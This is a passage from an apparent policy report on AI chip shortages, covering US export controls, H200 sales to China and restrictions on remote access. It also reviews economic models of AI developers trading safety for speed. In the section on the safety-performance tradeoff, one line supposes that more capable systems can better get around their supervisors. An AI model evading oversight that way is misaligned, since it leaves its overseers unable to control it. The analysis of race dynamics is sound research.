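After dropping the caps, the Trump administration negotiated with countries one at a time. During President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed on a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Press reports described a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with about a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. In return, the UAE promised to invest in data centres in the United States.

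Export licences came more slowly than the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports equivalent to up to 35,000 advanced Blackwell chips each to G42 and to Humain, a company backed by the Saudi state. These were large amounts by most countries' standards, but far below the figures in the press reports.

These deals resemble Israel's agreement with Pfizer, in which a small, rich buyer offered something the seller wanted besides money. Israel offered health data, and the Gulf states offer energy, capital and quick construction. However, an American company can still use an accelerator in Abu Dhabi, while no one else could use a dose sent to Israel. The United States therefore gives up less compute than it exports. It does give up some physical control, since a foreign government could seize the building or cut off its power.

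War has also made the Gulf a less secure place for chips. After war between the United States and Iran began in 2026, Iran's military publicly threatened AI sites, including OpenAI's planned data centre in the UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that a short war would leave the returns on a data centre in the UAE about 1.7 per cent below those in the United States. In their long-war scenario, which assumes a one-year delay and higher building and insurance costs, the UAE would fall from first place to sixth, with returns about 7.8 per cent below those in the United States.

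Trump set up the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. It invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, cloud services, models and applications. Groups that the government selects can get help from American diplomats and federal lenders, but they still need export licences. The programme makes accelerators easier for some countries to pay for but does not reserve any for them. During a shortage, a buyer with a federal loan may take chips that another buyer would have received.

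Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025, is a declaration of cooperation on the supply chain from minerals to chips and data centres. Its first signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia, and Qatar, the UAE and India joined in early 2026. Members can trade goods such as Korean memory, Japanese chipmaking materials and Gulf energy. But the declaration contains no guarantee of accelerators for any member and no penalty for halting exports. Such omissions can matter a great deal. When India banned vaccine exports, COVAX had no way to recover the doses it had paid for.

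### H200 sales to China

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China and that the US government would take a quarter of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. Officials had previously refused such licences by default, but would now judge each application on its merits. The change covered chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, which included the H200 but not the B200.

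To qualify for a licence, an exporter must keep its total shipments of the chip to China and Macau to no more than half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. It must also certify that the sale will not delay any existing or new order from an American customer or divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no faster than the exporter claims. The conditions do not cover how a buyer tests its AI models, so careful and reckless developers have the same chance of a licence.

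The cap on H200 exports to China, set at half of US volume, is looser than it sounds because it counts past American sales, and most American buyers had bought their H200s before 2026. IFP estimated that the cap would allow between 787,000 and one million H200s even if Nvidia sold no more in the United States. One million would have given Chinese developers about four times the computing power that China's own factories could supply in 2026. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million.

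The certification is far stricter, at least on paper. Nvidia was reportedly offering H200s to Chinese buyers at about $27,000 each, while online prices in the United States were $30,000 to $34,000. IFP argues that an export takes chips from an American buyer if even one American customer would have bought at the Chinese price but could not. Big American customers may already pay less than $27,000, but only Nvidia and its customers know what they pay. The rule gives officials no method for deciding whether an export has taken chips from American buyers.

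The evidence of diversion is much stronger for newly made chips, because the H200 competes with better chips for memory. Read literally, the certification would block nearly all such production while supplies are short. The EU had to go to court to find out how binding a comparable assurance from AstraZeneca was.

China's government limited the H200 trade more visibly than the American certification did. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March, then switched capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. Huang said in mid-March that production for China would restart. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that by November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China, although it held some American licences, and that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. At $27,000 each, those chips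 would be worth about $16 billion. Nvidia's sales forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 assumes no revenue from data-centre accelerators in China.

The US and China may both have lost out when Nvidia made H200s for China in early 2026. IFP judges that these chips probably used capacity that American customers wanted, yet many of them then sat where no developer could use them.

### The bills in Congress

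The idea of giving American buyers priority came from Congress. The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill, would have required chip sellers to give American customers the right of first refusal before selling advanced accelerators to China and other embargoed countries. The Senate included it in its version of that year's defence bill, but negotiators removed it from the final text in December. IFP sees the GAIN AI Act's influence in the January rule's condition that exports must not delay American orders.

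The bill had a practical advantage over the rule. Under the rule, the seller certifies that no American customer wants the chips, even though it profits from exporting them. The bill's right of first refusal would let customers say whether they want the chips. But it would also let a large cloud company buy chips mainly to keep them from a foreign competitor. Nvidia opposed the bill.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would treat accelerators somewhat like weapons. Congressional committees would have 30 days to review a licence to export advanced chips to China or another adversary, and Congress could block the sale. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by a large majority in January 2026. It would not give any American buyer earlier access to chips.

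In early December 2026 lawmakers were again trying to attach stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill, and the Washington Sun reported on 3 December that they were seeking Trump's approval. Lawmakers use the defence bill for such proposals because Congress passes one almost every year, while most standalone bills never reach a vote. A law would also last longer than the Commerce Department's rules. Within two years the department had issued country caps, abandoned them, allowed H200 sales to China and then restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad.

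### Renting accelerators from abroad

That last restriction addressed a gap in the earlier controls, which stopped Chinese companies from importing the best chips but not from using them over the internet. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was suspected of selling Chinese firms remote access. The US government said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) that it wanted to bring the controls on remote use into line with those on physical shipments.

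The rule took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. That is far too few to train a frontier model. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting work between sites, because data centres that share work over a network count as one.

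Operators that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also applies if a data centre that bought its chips for local customers later switches to Chinese ones.

Exporters now also need licences to send advanced accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which were never embargoed, because American officials fear that chips will pass through them to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are largely exempt, subject to reporting. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. The requirement may well reduce smuggling, but it also gives American companies faster access to accelerators in five growing markets.

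The rule's threshold is low, but it will be hard to enforce. An exporter is liable only for what it knows, a tenant can rent through a subsidiary whose ownership is hard to trace, and tenants can change from month to month without any chips moving. Morrison Foerster also says some of the government's claims about the legality of past arrangements are contestable. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule.

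Lenders and companies reacted before any licence decision. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. At least two makers of Nvidia servers suspended deliveries in South-East Asia. Tencent warned that its next models could take longer, and Alibaba said it might scale back its data centre plans.

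Overseas data centres supplied about 30 per cent of Chinese developers' AI compute, according to an analyst at Hutong Research, an advisory firm. IFP had expected the overseas compute available to them to grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If operators obey the rule, Chinese developers may therefore lose more in future growth than in chips they already use.

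### Buying ahead of the curbs

Chinese companies had expected the restriction. On 12 November, four days before the government published the rule, The Business Times' *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026) reported that some had contacted overseas data-centre operators about reserving capacity. A major Chinese cloud provider had discussed whether to reserve some, and smaller AI developers were considering the same. The companies feared that a scandal involving Huang would push Washington into tighter controls. The report relied on three unnamed people and gave no quantities.

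Chinese developers rushed to secure accelerators much as governments hurried to sign vaccine contracts before others did in the summer of 2020. The governments feared that rivals would reserve the supply, while the developers feared that a government would close the market. Either fear gives a buyer reason to order before it knows how much it needs. A developer that expects to need 5,000 accelerators next summer might rent them in November and leave some idle, which would reduce the capacity available to other customers in the meantime.

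The November rule gave these late reservations little protection. Services already running have 90 days before the licence requirement applies to them, and contracts for future capacity may not get even that. This should make a rush less rewarding next time. But frequent policy changes may also encourage hoarding, if companies conclude that they should reserve capacity much earlier, whenever relations between the two governments worsen.

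China's government has been pressing its companies to use domestic chips, which helps explain why it held back the H200s. Every imported accelerator replaces one that a Chinese chipmaker could have sold, and those chipmakers need customers to improve. Similarly, during the COVID-19 pandemic, China relied on domestic vaccines and never approved the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for general use on the mainland.

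Huang argued to Patel that the controls would fail because China had plenty of chips. He said Chinese companies could link together larger numbers of slower chips, since the country had abundant electricity, and that Huawei had already shipped millions of chips. Patel replied that by some estimates China produced about a tenth as much computing power as America, and that Huawei's 910C chip had a third to half the performance of the H200.

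Evidence from late 2026 favours Patel, at least in the short run. Kok and colleagues cite an analyst who puts SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 98 per cent of capacity, with buyers such as DeepSeek waiting more than a year for the latest chips. Nvidia still had 55 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025. Huang may be right in the longer run, since a captive market gives Chinese chipmakers money and a reason to expand.

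The shortage will affect some Chinese developers more than others. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba own large domestic data centres, while start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax may have to rent compute from these larger rivals. American export controls could therefore shift compute from China's smaller AI companies to its largest.

### How far accelerators resemble vaccine doses

Vaccine doses and accelerators both came from a few makers who could not meet demand, but buyers use them differently, which affects how long a shortage lasts and how willing anyone is to share. The supplies that vaccine makers competed for, such as filters, sterile bags and time on filling lines, fall between doses and accelerators in how they are used.

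| | Vaccine doses | Accelerators | Vaccine-making inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What buyers do with it | Protect people directly | Build and run AI models in competition with other developers | Make doses in competition with other vaccine makers |
| When buyers have enough | After two or three doses per person | No clear limit | When factories can meet the demand for doses |
| How long it lasts | One use | Several years, and the owner can rent it to users in other countries | One use for a bag, many years for a filling line, which the owner can hire out |
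| Makers | 13 had sold doses by November 2020 | Several designers, but TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips and three firms make nearly all HBM | A few companies, mostly American and European |
| Who gains when a rival goes without | Almost nobody, because infections travel | Rival developers, and governments that see AI as a contest | Rival vaccine makers, and countries that want their own doses sooner |

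Whether buyers' need has a limit matters most for predicting how a shortage ends. Rich countries stopped competing for vaccine once they had more than their people would take, and by 2022 COVAX had trouble giving doses away. No such limit is in sight for accelerators. IFP reports that the compute for training frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that Google has said its capacity must double every six months, or grow a thousandfold in five years. Buyers may stop earlier if their customers or investors lose interest, but they would then be stopping for lack of money while still wanting more compute.

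Renting partly makes up for a lack of accelerators, since a developer can use someone else's while the chips stay where they are. That makes sharing easier to start and end, but controls harder to enforce.

Vaccine-making inputs are the closer match for accelerators because their buyers were producers. A company with more filters could make more vaccine and win more contracts, just as a developer with more accelerators can build better models and win more customers. The American priority ratings put domestic vaccine makers first, and the January 2026 rule likewise allows H200 exports only after American customers have what they need. Outsiders cannot tell in either case how much of foreign buyers' wait the policy caused.

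Accelerators differ from vaccines in what would persuade a government to share them. The White House sent India supplies for making vaccines in April 2021, when American production was already secure, and extra doses made in India threatened no one in the United States. The US government has no such reason to help Chinese developers train better models, since it regards their progress as the danger. It might release accelerators to allies more readily, but their companies also compete with American ones, and the November rule requires companies in Singapore and Brazil to apply for licences that their American rivals do not need.

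## When scarcity makes developers cut safety: the models

Economists and AI researchers have written small mathematical models of developers racing to build a powerful AI system. In each model, a developer chooses between going faster and being more careful, and the best choice depends on what its rivals do. The modellers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would gain by changing its choice alone. Only one of these models lets developers buy compute at a price that can rise. The others are still relevant to compute scarcity, because a shortage can change how many rivals there are and how close they are to one another in the race.

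### Why close rivals take risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race that most later modellers cite. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, then picks a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

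A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. To overtake, the second team must set its safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is s, overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore does not try to overtake as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition, which is Δ/e, capped at 1.

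With enmity at 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead sets its safety at 0.3 and runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the risk rises to 90 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, a leader who is 0.3 ahead sets its safety at 0.6. Safety is lower when rivals are close because any further precaution by the leader would let the runner-up win the race.

More teams also mean a smaller average gap between the top two. When µ and e are both 1, two teams produce a disaster 67 per cent of the time and five teams 83 per cent. Knowledge of capabilities also raises the risk. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the figures fall to 50 and 80 per cent.

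The model does not include purchases, so it does not predict the effects of a chip shortage. It does support the idea that a shortage eases the pressure to cut safety on a developer that pulls away and increases it on leaders left nearly level. A shortage could also lower µ, which measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If dropping safety work becomes one of the few ways to free up chips, a team gains more by dropping it, which corresponds to a lower µ. In every version of the model, a lower µ leads to more disasters.

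### When compute gets dearer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put compute into the race. Each developer buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance (Xₚ) and safety (Xₛ). Its performance p and its safety s are:

p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

B and A measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, while β and α measure how much that work benefits from extra compute. If β is 0.5, a developer needs four times the compute to double its performance. Safety s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so the chance of a safe outcome is s/(1 + s). If s is 4, that chance is 80 per cent.

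The important number is θ, the strength of the safety-performance tradeoff. If θ is 1, doubling a system's performance halves its odds of being safe unless the developer spends more on safety. If θ is 0, better systems are no harder to keep safe. θ can also be negative, as it may be for self-driving cars, since few people would buy a car that drives well but crashes often.

With two developers, the first wins with probability q = p₁/(p₁ + p₂). In the main version either developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins, so the chance σ that nothing goes wrong is the first developer's chance of a safe outcome multiplied by the second's. If there is no disaster, the winner receives a prize worth 1. If there is one, both developers pay a cost d. Each developer therefore tries to maximise:

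σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xₛ + Xₚ)

For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive compute makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. If a developer multiplies all its compute by c, performance rises by a factor of c^β. Safety gains a factor of c^α from the extra safety compute but loses a factor of c^(θβ) because the system is more powerful, for a net factor of c^(α − θβ). When θ is greater than α/β, this exponent is negative, so having less compute makes the developer safer.

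When α = β = 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. In this example, each developer starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a safe outcome, then loses half its compute and divides the rest in the same proportions as before. At θ = 2 the exponent is −0.5, so the odds rise to 4 × 0.5^(−0.5) = 5.7 and the chance of a safe outcome rises from 80 to about 85 per cent. At θ = 0.5 the exponent is 0.25, so the odds fall to 3.4 and the chance falls to about 77 per cent. With two such developers, the chance that neither causes a disaster starts at 64 per cent, then rises to 72 per cent at θ = 2 or falls to 59 per cent at θ = 0.5.

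Real developers would not keep the same split. Solving the same equations for two identical developers who each receive a fixed quota of chips, and who lose only the prize if there is a disaster, gives smaller changes:

| θ | Chance of a safe outcome before | After losing half the compute, same split | After losing half the compute, new split | Safety's share of compute, before and after the new split |
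|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 85% | 81% | 67% → 59% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 40% → 40% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 77% | 78% | 33% → 36% |

When a shortage makes a developer's system safer, the developer gains less from further precautions and more from winning, so it moves chips from safety to performance, which undoes most of the improvement. It moves chips back to safety when the shortage makes its system less safe. In both cases, this reduces the shortage's effect on safety but doesn't reverse it.

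The last column matters for monitoring developers by the share of compute they spend on safety, such as the 6 per cent that Anthropic reported for one week in July. At θ = 2 that share falls even though the outcome gets slightly safer, and at θ = 0.5 it rises even though the outcome gets worse. Changes in the share are therefore hard to interpret when total compute is also changing.

The quota matters because Jensen and colleagues studied a price rise, whereas Nvidia and TSMC mostly hold their prices and make customers wait. For identical developers the dividing line is the same either way, because both leave each developer with less compute. But a price rise uses up a developer's budget, while a quota leaves it with cash to spend on staff, including safety staff, whom the model leaves out.

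The results also rest on computer runs, not proofs. Jensen and colleagues picked many combinations of parameter values and had a program adjust the two developers' choices until neither could gain by changing its own. They called a claim a "robust observation" if it held every time. The model doesn't let developers join or leave the race, so it misses one of the main effects a shortage might have, which is to change who is racing.

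### How strong is the tradeoff?

Nobody has measured θ. Jensen and colleagues point to 2022 work in which language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved at similar rates as they grew. That suggests a low θ, but the models were chatbots. How a chatbot answers harmful requests may be weak evidence about a system that could act on its own.

The sign of θ also depends on whether one counts incidents or harm. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that a more capable system may misbehave less often and still do more damage, because each incident is worse. If the rate of bad behaviour halves while the harm from each incident triples, expected harm rises by half. In that case, θ would be negative if measured by incidents but positive if measured by harm.

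θ is probably low for everyday failures, since customers notice an unreliable product and leave. It is probably higher for a loss of control, because a more capable system is better able to get around its supervisors, and supervision does not obviously improve as fast. If so, an even shortage might increase everyday failures slightly while reducing the risk of the worst ones.

### When some developers get more than others

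A real shortage affects developers unevenly, because some have old contracts, ready data centres or a friendly government. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, these advantages are like paying a lower price than rivals.

In the model, a small advantage can reduce safety. As one developer's compute gets cheaper, the chance of a safe outcome at first falls unless θ is low, because the favoured developer uses much of the extra compute to build a more powerful system while its rival is still close enough to threaten it. As the price drops further, the chance rises towards certainty, because the rival can hardly compete and the favoured developer can afford enough compute to win while being careful.

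The second half of that result assumes that developers lose something in a disaster besides the prize, and that the prize has a fixed size. If a more capable system earns more money, as it does for AI companies today, a developer with no serious rival still has a reason to use its advantage to improve performance rather than safety. An overwhelming lead is therefore less reassuring in practice than in the model.

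An advantage in compute must also be very large to be overwhelming. With β = 0.5, a developer that spends four times as much compute on performance as its rival wins two races out of three. If the advantage is tenfold, about the ratio of American to Chinese production of computing power that Patel put to Huang, the weaker side still wins almost one race in four. Even if it is a hundredfold, the weaker side wins one in eleven. No frontier developer in the United States has a lead that large over the others.

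An export control on one developer and a subsidy to its rival may have opposite effects on risk, even if they produce the same gap between the two. Safety falls as one developer's compute gets cheaper and rises as it gets more expensive, again unless θ is low. The gain comes from the restricted developer building a less powerful system.

Jensen and colleagues also looked at which developer to favour, in runs where one developer was twice as productive as the other and the favoured one paid half price. Helping the stronger developer was best when θ was moderately high, because it relieved the pressure on the likely winner. Helping neither was best when θ was very high. When θ was low, helping the stronger developer did worse than helping the weaker one, because a wider gap made the weaker one cut corners to keep up.

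That last result holds only if a losing developer can cause a disaster. In a second version of the model, where only the winner can, helping the stronger developer is better for any θ above −1. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner's system is dangerous. This seems reasonable if the danger comes from one decisive system. It fits poorly if any company near the frontier could release something harmful, because a careless developer that is behind then matters as much as the leader.

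Helping the more careful developer reliably reduces risk only in special cases. It is better to help a developer that thinks safety is very hard than one that thinks it is easy, provided that only the winner can cause a disaster. But if the developers differ in how much they fear a disaster, helping the more fearful one can increase the risk, because its reckless rival responds to the pressure by cutting safety and the careful developer may not be able to make up for that. In many runs it was safer to help the reckless developer, since the careful one would not cut safety much to catch up.

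More chips keep a developer ahead of its rivals only if extra compute continues to give it an advantage that matters. Fogelson and colleagues compare a developer that spends more on compute every year with one whose spending stays fixed, while both benefit from better chips and algorithms. The gap between them eventually closes on any measure with a maximum, such as a test scored out of 100, but usually persists on measures without one. Coding ability can be measured either way. Customers who want short tasks done correctly will eventually find little difference between the two developers' systems, while customers who want ever longer tasks done will keep preferring the system from the developer that spends more. If most customers want only short tasks done, the lead from a chip advantage will fade and the rivals will end up close together again.

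*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tests whether people who fall behind take more risks, using the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and had a higher immediate payoff. Each Unsafe choice raised that player's own chance of a setback at the end if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each extra round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

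The preregistered tests found no effects. People facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent chose Unsafe about as often as people facing 60 per cent, and a player's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. A later analysis of how each race unfolded found that players who were level and had just chosen Safe had about 80 per cent higher odds of choosing Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Being ahead made players more cautious when both had last chosen Safe.

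The second finding is weaker than the paper's title implies. It was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for each player's first move, and it reversed slightly for players who had just chosen Unsafe. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, unlike the shared disaster in the models. The finding about how players responded to a rival's recklessness looks more solid. It suggests that if a shortage pushed even one developer to cut safety where others could see it, the others could become less careful too.

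### How many developers are racing

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to be first with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most mental work. Each firm divides its limited resources between safety and speed, and more speed improves its chance of being first. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put more of the total into speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it comes.

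They also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, the firms race even though they all expect to lose from AGI, whereas with fewer firms each expects to gain. In a UChicago Harris (2026) article, Dziuda explains that firms go on "because other firms are racing", and that a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

Suppose three firms race for a prize worth 10, with a 40 per cent chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm 20, whether or not it raced. Each firm expects 0.6 × 10/3 − 0.4 × 20 = −6 from the race. A firm that drops out while the others keep racing at the same risk expects −8, because it still faces the catastrophe and has given up its chance at the prize. So all three race, though each would be better off at 0 if they all stopped. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, concludes that such a race stops only if developers bear the cost of ruin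 themselves, and calculates how much legal liability would make waiting worthwhile again.

A shortage that affects every firm always delays AGI, but its effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, a shortage makes AGI more likely to go wrong, because firms that expect to gain from AGI would use some of any extra resources to protect that gain. Above the critical number, a shortage makes AGI less likely to go wrong.

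In this model, spreading a fixed supply of chips over more developers makes the race faster and more dangerous, whereas spreading scarce vaccine doses over more countries would have saved lives. Dziuda suggests that a government might do better by limiting the number of competitors and then helping those that remain. That would concentrate the industry, which critics of the approach would count as a danger in its own right. The model also assumes that firms choose their split only once.

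Nobody knows the critical number for the real industry. It depends on how much firms value being first and how likely they think a catastrophe is, and people who run AI companies disagree about both.

### How much the prize matters

Developers might race because they want the benefits of AI soon, because they bear only part of the danger they create, or because a rival could take the market. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate these motives. In Gan's model, three developers go from AI that can automate engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe caused by any developer wipes out all three.

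Racing developers put half their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months. If they all had to follow one rule, set only to maximise their joint profits, they would take 69 months and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 6 per cent.

To see why, consider a developer deciding whether to accept one more month of delay. Delay reduces the cumulative hazard, Gan's running total of danger, which stands at about 1.39 when the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under the common rule, the developers accept the month if it cuts the total by at least 0.0025, which is just their monthly discount rate (r). A racing developer demands much more. With N developers the hurdle is:

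Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here π is the prize's share of the total value at stake, and κ measures how much an early arrival improves a developer's odds of winning it. The first term, 0.0075, is three times the discount rate because each developer counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. The second term is the incentive to race for the prize. With κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, it is 0.075, ten times the first term. A racing developer therefore accepts another month only if it cuts the hazard by about 0.083.

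Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after making each developer bear the full danger of its own speed closes only 39 per cent. The two motives multiply each other, so neither order gives the true share. The average of the two is 65 per cent. With a starting risk of 25 per cent instead of 75, the average drops to 44 per cent, and the prize no longer accounts for most of the gap.

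The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose κ so that racing developers would spend exactly half their compute on research. If the starting risk is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ produces that result. None of these figures is a forecast, and the model is more useful for explaining why developers would race than for estimating how much faster they would go.

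Gan's model does not include a shortage, and every developer's compute doubles every six months. But its equations imply what a sudden, equal cut would do. Research speed depends on the amount of compute used for research. If every developer lost a third of its compute, each would raise its research share from 50 to 75 per cent and finish on the same date, while customers' share would fall from 45 to 20 per cent. If every developer lost half, research would reach the model's limit of 95 per cent, customers would get nothing, and the developers would finish about nine days late.

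The model is too pessimistic about what a shortage can do, because it ignores the money customers pay. A real company that cut off its customers would soon have trouble paying for chips. The model also understates the harm to safety research. It makes learning depend on the share of compute that goes to safety, not the amount, so in the model, losing a third of the safety team's chips does no harm. Still, it corrects a common assumption by showing that a shortage of chips slows research only to the extent that developers cannot take the missing chips from someone else.

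*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking chips from customers with taking them from capability research when a regulator wants more safety research. Taking them from capability research delays new systems, and with them the day when chips freed from research can serve customers, while taking them from customers does not. In the baseline, taking chips from customers does less harm if customers can use all the freed chips at once. But each extra chip taken harms customers more than the last, so beyond a certain point slowing capability research does less harm. A shortage leaves customers with fewer chips to begin with, which probably brings that point closer. A developer left to itself would choose on other grounds, since capability research may win it the prize and safety research does not.

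In Gan's model of the race, the risk of catastrophe rises with the number of developers. With two developers instead of three, capability research falls from 50 to 11 per cent of compute and the risk from 75 to 53 per cent. With four, research rises to the 95 per cent limit and the risk to 81 per cent. On these figures, a shortage that drove one of three developers out would do far more for safety than one that cut all three developers' compute equally.

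A shortage that left one developer with very few chips, but did not drive it out, would reduce risk less. Gan finds that when one developer voluntarily cuts its research almost to nothing, its two rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the improvement that a common rule would bring. A developer that could not get chips would be in much the same position. If the prize were smaller, the rivals could respond to a small cut by speeding up.

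### What rivals can see

The models so far let developers choose only once, but real developers watch one another and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate of its own. Danger begins when the more advanced firm gets ahead of what is known about safety. If the danger is low, the only equilibrium is for both firms to race. If it is high, the only equilibrium is for them to pace themselves. Firms that are level pause together near the safety threshold, while a firm that is behind races to catch up and a firm that is ahead chooses when to wait. If the danger is in between, two firms facing identical conditions might race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.

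Faster safety progress also favours pacing. A chip shortage that lowered the firms' top speed while safety research continued would make safety progress relatively faster. It would also increase the danger of each step of progress, which again favours pacing. But each step would take longer to bring its reward, which has the same effect as making the firms less patient and so more inclined to race. In the model, a shortage could therefore encourage either pacing or racing, though it seems to do most good if safety research does not depend on the same chips.

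Firms find it harder to hold back together when each can hide how far its internal systems have advanced, since a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found, by contrast, that knowledge of rivals' capabilities adds to the danger. In their race each team decides only once, so learning that a rival is close can only lead it to cut safety. When firms can respond to each other over time, this knowledge also lets each one reward the other for holding back.

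In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), stopping is permanent, and the outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts the other to be rational. With little trust, both race until disaster is certain, and with a lot, they almost always stop. With moderate trust, better information about the rival can at first make things worse, because a firm that expects to see its rival stop would rather wait and stop second. Data on chip purchases could help each firm see what the other is doing, but they don't show how it uses the chips.

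### Where governments fit in

Governments barely appear in these models, although they now decide who may buy many of the chips. The closest is an unnamed authority in Jensen and colleagues' model that sets prices to make AI safer. The American government has other aims when it licenses exports, including keeping American developers ahead, and to serve that aim it may well choose a gap between rivals that is bad for safety.

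A RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a game. Both would grow fastest by cooperating, but in the basic game each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Adding new weapons, repeated rounds or the chance of a first strike makes the rivalry worse. The models of companies don't include sabotage, and the most a developer can do to harm a rival in them is to win the race. A government that expects sabotage might also treat a shortage as a chance to weaken the other side, which would make its own developers' lead less secure.

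### When scarcity sharpens or dampens racing

| What decides it | Scarcity sharpens racing or lowers safety when | Scarcity dampens racing or raises safety when |
|---|---|---|
| The safety-performance tradeoff | More capable systems are not much harder to make safe (θ below α/β) | More capable systems are much harder to make safe (θ above α/β) |
| The gap between leaders | The stragglers drop out and the leaders are almost level | One developer gets so far ahead that the others stop competing |
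| The number of developers | There are few, and each loses resources it would partly have spent on safety | There are many, and the shortage drives some out or leaves each with less |
| The developers at the back | They cut corners to catch up, and their systems can cause a disaster | Only the winner's system is dangerous |
| Who gives up the missing chips | Safety teams do | Capability researchers do, because the developer cannot afford to lose customers |

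Some rows are better supported than others. The first rests on a formula that anyone can check, but the result depends on θ, which nobody has measured. The second appears in models with quite different structures, so it is more trustworthy than any of the figures, though an overwhelming lead is safe only under assumptions that AI companies do not clearly meet. The last is based mostly on factors the models leave out, and it is the easiest to check against what developers have done.

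Across the models, how a shortage divides chips between developers can matter as much as its size. A shortage that hits everyone equally mostly preserves their relative positions, so the outcome depends on the tradeoff and on who inside each company loses chips. The present shortage is unequal. Export controls keep China short of chips without putting it out of the race. Among the leading American developers, long contracts and places in the queue for chips give some an advantage, but one too small to discourage the others. Jensen and colleagues found that helping one developer can make everyone less safe when advantages are in this range.

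## What shortage and rivalry did to safety in practice

Models of AI races depend on quantities that nobody has measured, so this section examines how real companies and governments have behaved, starting with vaccine makers and their regulators.

### Approvals before the trials had finished

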